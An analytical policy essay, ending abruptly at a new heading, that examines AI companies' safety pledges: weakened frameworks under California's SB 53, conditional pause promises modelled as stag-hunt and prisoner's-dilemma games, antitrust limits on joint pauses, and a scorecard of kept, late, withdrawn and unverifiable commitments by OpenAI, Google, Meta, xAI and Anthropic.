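A company that can be punished for breaking a promise may respond by promising less. OpenAI's conduct gives this objection some support. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a second, narrower policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This is its official framework under SB 53, and the company describes it as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements".

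The Not For Private Gain coalition compared the new document with the older Preparedness Framework. Under the older framework, OpenAI would stop further development once a model reached "critical" capability, and would work with outsiders to test its safeguards. The coalition found no such stopping rule in the new document, and OpenAI says there only that it "may" seek outside input. The new document mostly covers models released to customers, while the older one includes models that OpenAI uses internally.

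Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved in the July attack seemed to have met OpenAI's definition of critical cyber capability. But California would struggle to use SB 53 to enforce a stopping rule that is missing from OpenAI's official framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and the company did pause some training when a later model, Astra, approached the critical level. The timing doesn't prove that fear of liability caused the retreat, because OpenAI also needed a document for the European code.

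A retreat to weaker promises may be worth accepting if companies keep them. A 90-day testing promise that companies keep one time in ten produces nine days of testing on average, while a 30-day promise that they keep nine times in ten produces 27. A regulator can also plan for 30 days of testing. But this argument holds only if enforcement makes companies much more reliable, and fines of $1 million may not do that.

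Defenders of laws like SB 53 can also point out that the retreat happens in public. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists and legislators can then compare the versions, as Not For Private Gain did with OpenAI's two policies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, rests its case for SB 53 largely on this kind of evidence. It expects disclosure to teach governments which stricter rules they need, and it accepts that California must improve its incident reporting and its capacity to check companies' claims. That seems right about the long run, but in the meantime a company that weakens its framework and explains why has complied with the law.

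The best reply is for legislators to stop relying on companies to choose their own duties. SB 53 requires each framework to cover ten subjects, including outside assessment and the risks of internal use, but a company decides how much to promise on each. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that complying with the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Legislators could require every large developer to let independent auditors test its safeguards, and to report any unauthorised break-in by its models, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company could not escape these duties by rewriting its framework.

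Minimum duties also have drawbacks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against fixing a particular biology test in law for ten years, but a much weaker one against requiring an audit, since the auditor can change the tests. California's nuisance claim is another sort of minimum duty, because it depends on the danger to the public and could apply to a company that had promised nothing. However, a company may not learn exactly what the duty requires until a judge rules, probably after an accident.

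Even with a legal minimum, companies would have reason not to promise more. Legislators could reduce that problem by penalizing a company less for openly weakening or withdrawing a promise than for secretly breaking it. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its framework.

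## Conditional promises: pledges that depend on rivals or governments

A company that fears punishment for breaking a promise can keep the strong wording and add a condition. "We will pause if our rivals pause" sounds nearly as demanding as "we will pause", but a company could race for ten years without breaking the promise if its rivals never paused.

A company can attach conditions to a pledge in good faith. If it slows down alone, it may hand the lead to a more careless rival, and a company that admits this is easier to trust than one that promises to slow down regardless and then rewrites its policy. The value of a conditional pledge depends on who controls the condition, who can check whether it has been met, and what the company does until then.

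### Four ways to word one promise

If a company says only that it will hold back a model it has built and considers dangerous, its pledge is unconditional, and nothing a rival or government does can release the company from it.

When a company pledges to hold back a model if its rivals do, the rivals control the condition. The pledge has no effect, and the company keeps building, until somebody can confirm that the rivals have held back too.

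A company can pledge to hold a model back if its rivals do the same, or to hold it back unless a rival goes ahead. Rivals control the condition in both cases, and the two pledges lead to the same behavior when every company can see what the others are doing. When none can, a company that said "if" goes ahead because it can't confirm that its rivals are holding back. The "unless" pledge is in force from the start, so a company that made it waits until it learns that a rival has gone ahead.

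A company can also say it will withhold the model once the law requires it. As a pledge, this adds almost nothing, because the company would have to obey the law anyway. It is more useful as advocacy, because legislators learn that the company would accept such a law.

| Wording | Real example | Who controls the condition? | Who can check it? | What happens meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nobody outside Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic waits after each frontier model |
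| If others do | Anthropic's June 2026 statement about a joint pause | Rivals in several countries | Nobody yet | Anthropic keeps building |
| Unless a rival does not | OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases | Any rival with a dangerous model | OpenAI, which must share supporting information | OpenAI keeps its full safeguards |
| Once the law requires it | The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law | Congress and the president | The agency that the law puts in charge | Anthropic waits only 14 days |

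### When holding back pays

Two companies must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they share the market but take risks that neither wants. A company that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose for now that a company that races alone gets 3.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The company can then expect:

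holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. At 50%, the company expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. The companies have the same problem as Aumann's stag hunters. Both would rather hold back together than do anything else, but they will race if they don't trust each other enough.

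If racing alone is instead worth 5, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* expected from holding back, whatever the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Even a company certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4, so trust does not solve the problem. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

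A penalty for racing alone can make holding back worthwhile again, but only if it is more than 1. A smaller penalty leaves racing alone worth more than the 4 each company gets when both hold back, and a penalty of exactly 1 makes the two choices equal only for a company that is certain its rival will hold back. A penalty of 2 brings the payoff from racing alone back down to 3, so holding back makes sense if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If a law penalized every company that raced, including when both did, a penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, so the companies would no longer need to trust each other.

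It is hard to know which version of the game AI companies are playing. An executive would value racing alone at 5 or much more if they expect the first company to automate AI research to win everything, but nearer 3 if they think a reckless race could end in a disaster that ruins the winner too. The payoffs also cover only the companies, and the public might lose far more from a race than the companies' payoff of 2 suggests.

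### What verification adds

A company that can see what its rival is doing can promise to hold back if the rival does. If it keeps that promise, its payoff is 4 when the rival holds back and 2 when the rival races, never 0. When racing alone has a payoff of 3, keeping the promise is better than always racing or always holding back, unless the company already knows what its rival will do. The company therefore has a selfish reason to keep its promise, which makes the promise credible.

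When racing alone pays 5, seeing the rival hold back is not enough. It tells the company that now is the most profitable moment to race. But the rival can watch too, and it can go back to racing when it catches the company cheating. Suppose two companies agree to hold back for 12 months, and one cheats from the first day. If the other takes *m* months to notice, the cheat averages this over the year:

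(5*m* + 2(12 − *m*)) / 12 = 2 + *m*/4

If the rival notices after three months, the cheating company averages 2.75, well below the 4 it would have averaged by keeping its word. If the rival takes ten months, the cheating company averages 4.5 and does better than if it had kept its word. The two choices break even when detection takes eight months. Evaluators with continuing access to both companies would probably notice well before that, but the calculation assumes that a lead of a few months doesn't decide the race. If it does, even quick detection may come too late.

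When two companies have each promised to hold back if the other does, both can keep racing and truthfully say that they are waiting for the other. Verification can't solve this problem, because neither company is breaking its promise. The companies need a common starting date, or one of them has to go first. Going first is less risky if it is temporary. A company could hold back for 60 days and say publicly that it will continue only if its rivals join in, so that it loses no more than 60 days if they don't.

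A conditional pledge is credible if the company would rather hold back along with its rivals than race ahead while they hold back, or if it faces a penalty large enough to change its preference. Outsiders must also be able to tell whether the condition has been met. Even a credible pledge has no effect if its condition is never met.

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, made a conditional pledge in an essay. It wrote that if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the essay acknowledges what a credible pause would need, which is an agreed trigger, an agreed way to lift it, somebody to adjudicate, and several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stopping under the same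 conditions. None of this is in place yet. "We expect" is also softer than "we will". Rivals can infer from the statement that an approach might be welcome, which is useful, but for now it requires nothing of Anthropic.

### The clauses in OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the industry's best-known conditional promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years, with details left to case-by-case agreements.

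Keeping this promise would mean giving up the race altogether, and OpenAI itself decides whether each condition for doing so is met. It judges whether the other project shares its values, whether it is careful enough, and how likely it is to succeed. Executives at a company worth over a trillion dollars would have to conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and trustworthy, and they have a strong incentive to doubt one or the other. The charter also sets no date by which OpenAI must assess rival projects, so it can avoid breaking the promise by never assessing them.

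Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. First, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

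This clause is much better than the charter's because OpenAI has to invoke it publicly. The reasoning behind it is also respectable, since strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's. But if OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that this barely raised the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge that argument. The argument could also prove wrong if a government forced the rival to withdraw its model, because OpenAI's weaker safeguards would then be the ones that mattered.

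Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion than OpenAI did. As of 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. The company said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protections. Unlike OpenAI, it did not commit to confirming a rival's conduct or to announcing that it was relaxing a protection. Outsiders would therefore struggle to show that Google DeepMind had relied on the condition improperly, or at all.

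Meta's definition of danger can depend on what its rivals have released. Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model can hardly be unique if a rival already sells one that does the same thing. So a rival's release could remove Meta's duty to stop, and Meta would not have to invoke an exception or tell anyone. Reviewers have since judged that both Meta and Google DeepMind weakened their promises to pause, but the same thing can happen under any policy that measures danger by comparison with what is already available. Such comparisons make sense because a model that repeats what any library offers isn't dangerous. They work badly when several companies approach the same danger together, because each can cite the others' models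 as a reason not to stop.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a nearly unconditional pledge. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

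In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the most demanding safeguards are now only in the second group. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of some of the reports.

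Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

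This reasoning is valid in the two-company game, where a company that is sure its rival will race gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. But Anthropic could have foreseen most of this in 2023, when competitors were already racing and the science of testing was even less mature. People who relied on the original promise presumably thought it was meant for exactly this situation.

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft and told *Time* about a different concern. He warned that without fixed thresholds that trigger a response, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Risk reports might catch a gradual change that a single threshold would miss, but someone still has to decide that the latest report is bad enough to stop.

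The condition about leading the race makes the pledge easier to keep, because a company with a comfortable lead can delay without falling behind. But it also means the pledge may never apply. If three companies are within a few months of each other, each can honestly believe that it isn't clearly ahead, and none of them will delay. Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it can't be sure whether it leads. The revision is also a reminder that a company can amend any voluntary pledge, including an unconditional one.

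### What Amodei promised alone and what awaits others

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei reversed this slightly. Of his plan's three steps, he committed Anthropic only to the embedded evaluators. Common limits on pace depended on other companies and partly on the government, and coordination with authoritarian countries depended on governments. He added that the steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

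That division makes sense in terms of the game. Admitting evaluators takes staff time and gives up some of a company's privacy, but it doesn't give rivals a lead. It also supplies the verification that any later agreement would need, so it is a sensible first step. The benefits Amodei hoped for would come mostly from the other steps, because evaluators alone don't provide more time for alignment research. He wrote that an extra year or two of that research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

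In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and pacing. He described Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following that framework, which the company hoped "to formalize over time". The company had begun working with evaluators, had put off pretraining its next model, and would adopt the 14-day waiting period.

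The waiting period in the proposed law is similar to Anthropic's, but it would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Under Anthropic's version, the company decides which models the waiting period applies to and whether to lengthen it.

Amodei called the 14 days "a first small step". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he said Anthropic might add days over time, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The same report attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström reads the gap as a refusal to wait longer without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same.

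Those explanations are compatible. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so keeping the newest model out of research would slow a company's progress considerably. With rivals only a few months behind, a company that waited 90 days after every new model could lose its lead within a generation or two, while one that waited 14 days probably would not. Anthropic adopted the part it could carry out alone without much risk to its lead, and asked Congress to require the rest of every company.

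The difference matters a good deal for safety. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. They estimate that the 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research, would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are highly uncertain, but Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising. The resulting delay would still be much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

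The November essay contains one more pledge, in a parenthesis. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, not on rivals or governments, so outsiders can't tell whether it has been met. Anthropic has also just raised $81 billion to build AI, which will make it very hard for the company to conclude that it shouldn't.

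### What Altman and Musk promised

Altman endorsed the September essay, but his most quoted line, about needing to pace the frontier, committed him to nothing. He also called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. This second statement is an unconditional pledge, but it was much less specific than Anthropic's, which included desks, badges, company laptops and a right to publish findings, and Altman promised only to share more soon.

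Musk endorsed the call but made no promise. Hassabis also endorsed it, adding only that the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Altman's is the only one of the three statements that an outsider can check, by asking whether evaluators have arrived at OpenAI.

Two days later Altman set out his position at more length, and Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* gives the fullest account of it. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Altman said that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but not stopping. He accepted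 the slower pace and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

This is in tension with the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's release. OpenAI could reply that lowering them would not be reckless, since it must first conclude that the overall risk would barely change. But if Altman means that American competitors should never be a reason for taking more risk, OpenAI could remove them from the clause now. His sentence leaves out Chinese competitors, the rivals American executives mention most often when explaining why they can't slow down.

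### Should a company stop alone?

Häggström thinks Anthropic should not wait for anyone else, because a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome. He makes a deliberately generous estimate of how much time the 14-day wait would add. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and nothing progresses during the waits, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He would be grateful for three more months of life if the only alternative were no delay, but Anthropic could also abandon the project.

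His position is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it this autumn in *Against SURA*. Häggström counts Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among those who defended it in reply.

In the June essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic argues against stopping alone because a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. Häggström's moral principle doesn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about the facts. If stopping would make a catastrophe more likely, someone who wants above all to avoid one should not stop.

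The disagreement is over how much a company gains by racing alone. If racing alone is worth 3 in the game, a company that stops publicly and irreversibly will get its rival to stop too, because the rival then gets 4 by stopping and only 3 by racing. If racing alone is worth 5, the rival will keep racing. So the case for stopping alone is strongest if the other companies' leaders are really as frightened as they said they were in September. There are more than two competitors, though, and the case is weaker if even one serious competitor isn't that frightened.

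If the best-known "safe" company shut down its research and said why, it might raise enough awareness for Congress to pass a law penalizing everyone who raced. But the company would lose its revenue and perhaps its influence while it waited, and Congress might do nothing.

Lifland proposes something between Häggström's position and Amodei's. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's plan for pacing mostly makes slowing down conditional on others agreeing to it, so he would keep developing until they did. The two could agree completely about what to do once everyone's intentions were known and still act very differently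 until then.

Mowshowitz objects to an earlier step in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices in a "Race to the Top", and he says this works better if Anthropic leads. Mowshowitz replies that leading also makes everyone else go faster, and that the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that leading is worth it. He mostly agrees with Amodei on the law. Both want a federal statute to set a minimum that states can exceed, and both want companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. This matters because much of Amodei's plan depends on legislation, and a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws could let Anthropic say its condition had been met when very little had changed.

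### Antitrust: a condition the companies cannot meet alone

A joint slowdown might be illegal even if every company wanted one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement.

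A safety justification might fail even if a court agreed to hear it. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company that relied on that could face years of litigation and triple damages.

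Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The scheme carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a high risk if the companies sign a formal agreement. The risk would be somewhat lower if each company instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

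Commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but each also worsens the companies' legal position, because a plaintiff would use it to prove that they had an agreement. An unconditional pledge by one company avoids this problem because it involves no agreement. A statute would largely avoid it too, since obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy. The "if others do" pledge carries the most legal risk of the four.

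Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to join. But his plan also involves limits on the rate of progress, and it is not obvious that a waiver for conversations would let companies agree on those limits. Felstead points out that a promise by federal officials not to sue would also not bind state attorneys general. European law is another obstacle because, as Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

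Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposes the waiver. He said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The legal risk is real even if the request is a ruse, and the chatbot subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay.

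Their complaint says that antitrust law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani reports that they trace the alleged coordination to the statement that laboratory employees signed in July, and don't object to the companies asking for an exemption or regulation. The public posts of 12 September seem weak evidence of an agreement, since Musk's "Dario is right" has no terms that anyone could keep or break.

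Altman thought OpenAI could start earning the public's confidence without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He and Amodei were largely talking about different things. A company can write safety cases, hire auditors and admit evaluators on its own, but it can't set a common limit on the pace of development alone. So Altman is right that antitrust law doesn't justify delaying most safety work, and Amodei is right that it hinders coordinated pacing.

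Antitrust law also doesn't stop Anthropic from adopting the 60-to-90-day wait now. The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own. Anthropic's reason for stopping at 14 days must therefore be commercial or strategic, and antitrust law is a poor excuse for a company's own speed.

When a step does need permission, a company can try to get it. It could draft a specific pacing agreement, with an outside auditor and a fixed end date, and ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge the plan, as businesses in other industries do. A favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits. But a company that had submitted a detailed plan and been refused would have much better grounds for saying it was waiting for the government than one that had only called for a waiver in an essay.

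## Track record: whether past promises were kept

When a company says it would slow down if the government allowed it, outsiders can check whether it kept earlier promises that needed nobody's permission.

People who do this can form very different impressions of the same company. In early 2025, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic's commitments had so far "held up pretty well". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Anthropic among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Amodei spoke before the biggest of Anthropic's changes, but he and the index's reviewers might have disagreed anyway, because a company that drops a promise has not necessarily broken it.

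### Six verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what its words require by the stated date or, if it gave none, in time for the promise to be useful | The document, appointment or access itself, confirmed by somebody outside the company |
| Kept late | The company did all of this, but too late | Dated copies of what it published |
| Broken | The date or trigger came while the promise still stood, and the company did something else | Proof that the trigger came, and of what the company then did |
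| Withdrawn before it fell due | The company cancelled or loosened the promise before the date or trigger came | Both versions of the text, and the date on which the old one would have applied |
| Overtaken by events | Something outside the company's control made the promise pointless or impossible | Evidence that the same event would have stopped any company |
| Impossible to tell | The wording fits both a kept and a broken promise, or only the company has the evidence | A particular record that the company could release |

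A new law can require what a company had already promised to do. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so if one publishes its first framework now, we can't tell whether it would have kept its promise without the law. We can still judge a company's promise when a rival pulls ahead, because competition makes the promise harder to keep but not impossible.

A company should not get credit for keeping a promise when outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that, a year after the commitments of July 2023, Grant Fergusson of the digital-policy group EPIC complained that outsiders did not know what the companies were testing for or what they had found. The companies knew both and could have published more.

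### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem over four years. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%.

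OpenAI gave its fullest reply that summer, after five senators asked whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the 20% of computing power had always been for safety work across the whole company. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which tied the 20% to a new team and one research problem. Routine safety testing of ChatGPT might count towards the pledge under Kwon's interpretation.

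The promise also gets easier to keep as OpenAI grows. Suppose it had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled that every year. It would have promised the research 20 units in total. By July 2027 it would have 1,600 units, so it could keep the whole promise with 1.25% of its capacity.

It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise, at least until July 2027. Fortune's report is good evidence that OpenAI starved the team of computing power in its first ten months, but the promise covered four years and didn't specify when the team would get its share. OpenAI could settle the question by letting an auditor add up the computing power it has used for superalignment since 2023. It could reasonably call its current computing budget a trade secret, but a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 can hardly be one now.

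### The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all kept this promise, but only Meta had to write a new document. The other three had published theirs before they signed, Google DeepMind four days before. Meta published its framework a week before the summit.

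xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing, and it did not explain how the company would choose and apply safeguards, which the Seoul text asks for. xAI promised a revised version within three months and missed that date too. It published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. Its only explanation at the summit was that the document was a draft.

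xAI published its framework late, and counting its promise as kept is generous. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The framework fulfills the promise to publish something, but it contains little of what the signatories said such frameworks would.

Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed at Seoul under its old name, Zhipu, did worse and broke its promise to publish a framework. The same reviewers, who collected evidence until June 2026, found that it still had not published one.

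### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the kind of report it had promised the White House in 2023. Twenty-two days later it published a model card, a short summary of a model's abilities and tests. The card ran to about six pages, and outside experts found it thin. Google published a much fuller technical report in June.

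Google replied that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But if the tests were finished, Google could have published the results. It had also opened the "experimental" model to free Gemini users within days of the release. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaching its Seoul commitments as well. Google answered that it was fulfilling them.

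Google's promise to the White House is best judged as kept, but late. The promise had no deadline, so Google can reasonably argue that it kept it to the letter. But under its terms, the reports should include tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", and a reader needs those by the time the model is deployed.

Google's rivals have also delayed or skipped safety reports. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

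### The bans on military use

According to the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta banned military applications, then gradually reversed the bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans differed more than this suggests.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers could not use its models for "military and warfare" | January 2024: removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons | Clearer rules, and some national-security uses fit its mission |
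| Anthropic | Usage rules restricted surveillance and other intelligence work | June 2024: allowed exceptions for selected government agencies | Carefully chosen government uses could benefit the public |
| Meta | Users of its Llama models could not use them for military purposes | November 2024: exempted American security agencies and their contractors | American open models should support American security |
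| Google | It would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: dropped both promises | Democracies should lead in AI amid global competition |

Google made a pledge about its own work, while the other three set rules for customers. Google had also never promised to avoid all military work. When its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the pledge in 2018, he said the company would keep working with the armed forces in areas like cybersecurity and training.

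A ban falls due when someone offers the company work the ban forbids. There is no clear public evidence that Anthropic, Meta or Google took such work before changing their rules, so all three bans are judged to have been withdrawn before they fell due. Google may have come close to doing such work. It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million five months after its change, though its 2018 rule might have allowed much of that work.

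OpenAI's case is less clear. In August 2023, while its ban was still in place, it joined a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build tools that find flaws in software. OpenAI later said it had not been clear whether the ban covered such work. We therefore can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, and OpenAI is responsible for the ambiguity because it wrote the ban.

Companies gave up these bans when military customers were becoming valuable. But a company that drops a broad ban can still hold to a narrower one, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

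### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, but he gave no deadline. The evaluators were to check on safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished products.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the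 things evaluators need. Accenture's position looks uncomfortably like that of the Gujarat auditors whom the factories chose and paid.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a better test. On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can make them remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

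This is an improvement on earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

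Deeper access left METR with more evidence that it could not publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

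The report is an imperfect test of the new promise. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than it described in October. METR's staff had also started work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). So Anthropic was partly promising to continue something it had already begun.

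A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's worry about rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker one for withholding it from legislators who offer to keep it secret.

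As of 5 December, Anthropic has kept its promise to give evaluators access. It is impossible to tell whether they can do everything Amodei said they would, because METR's November reports cover the speed of Anthropic's research and the risks of automating it, not its safety practices as a whole. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, so part of this record will soon need updating.

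### Is an open revision a breach?

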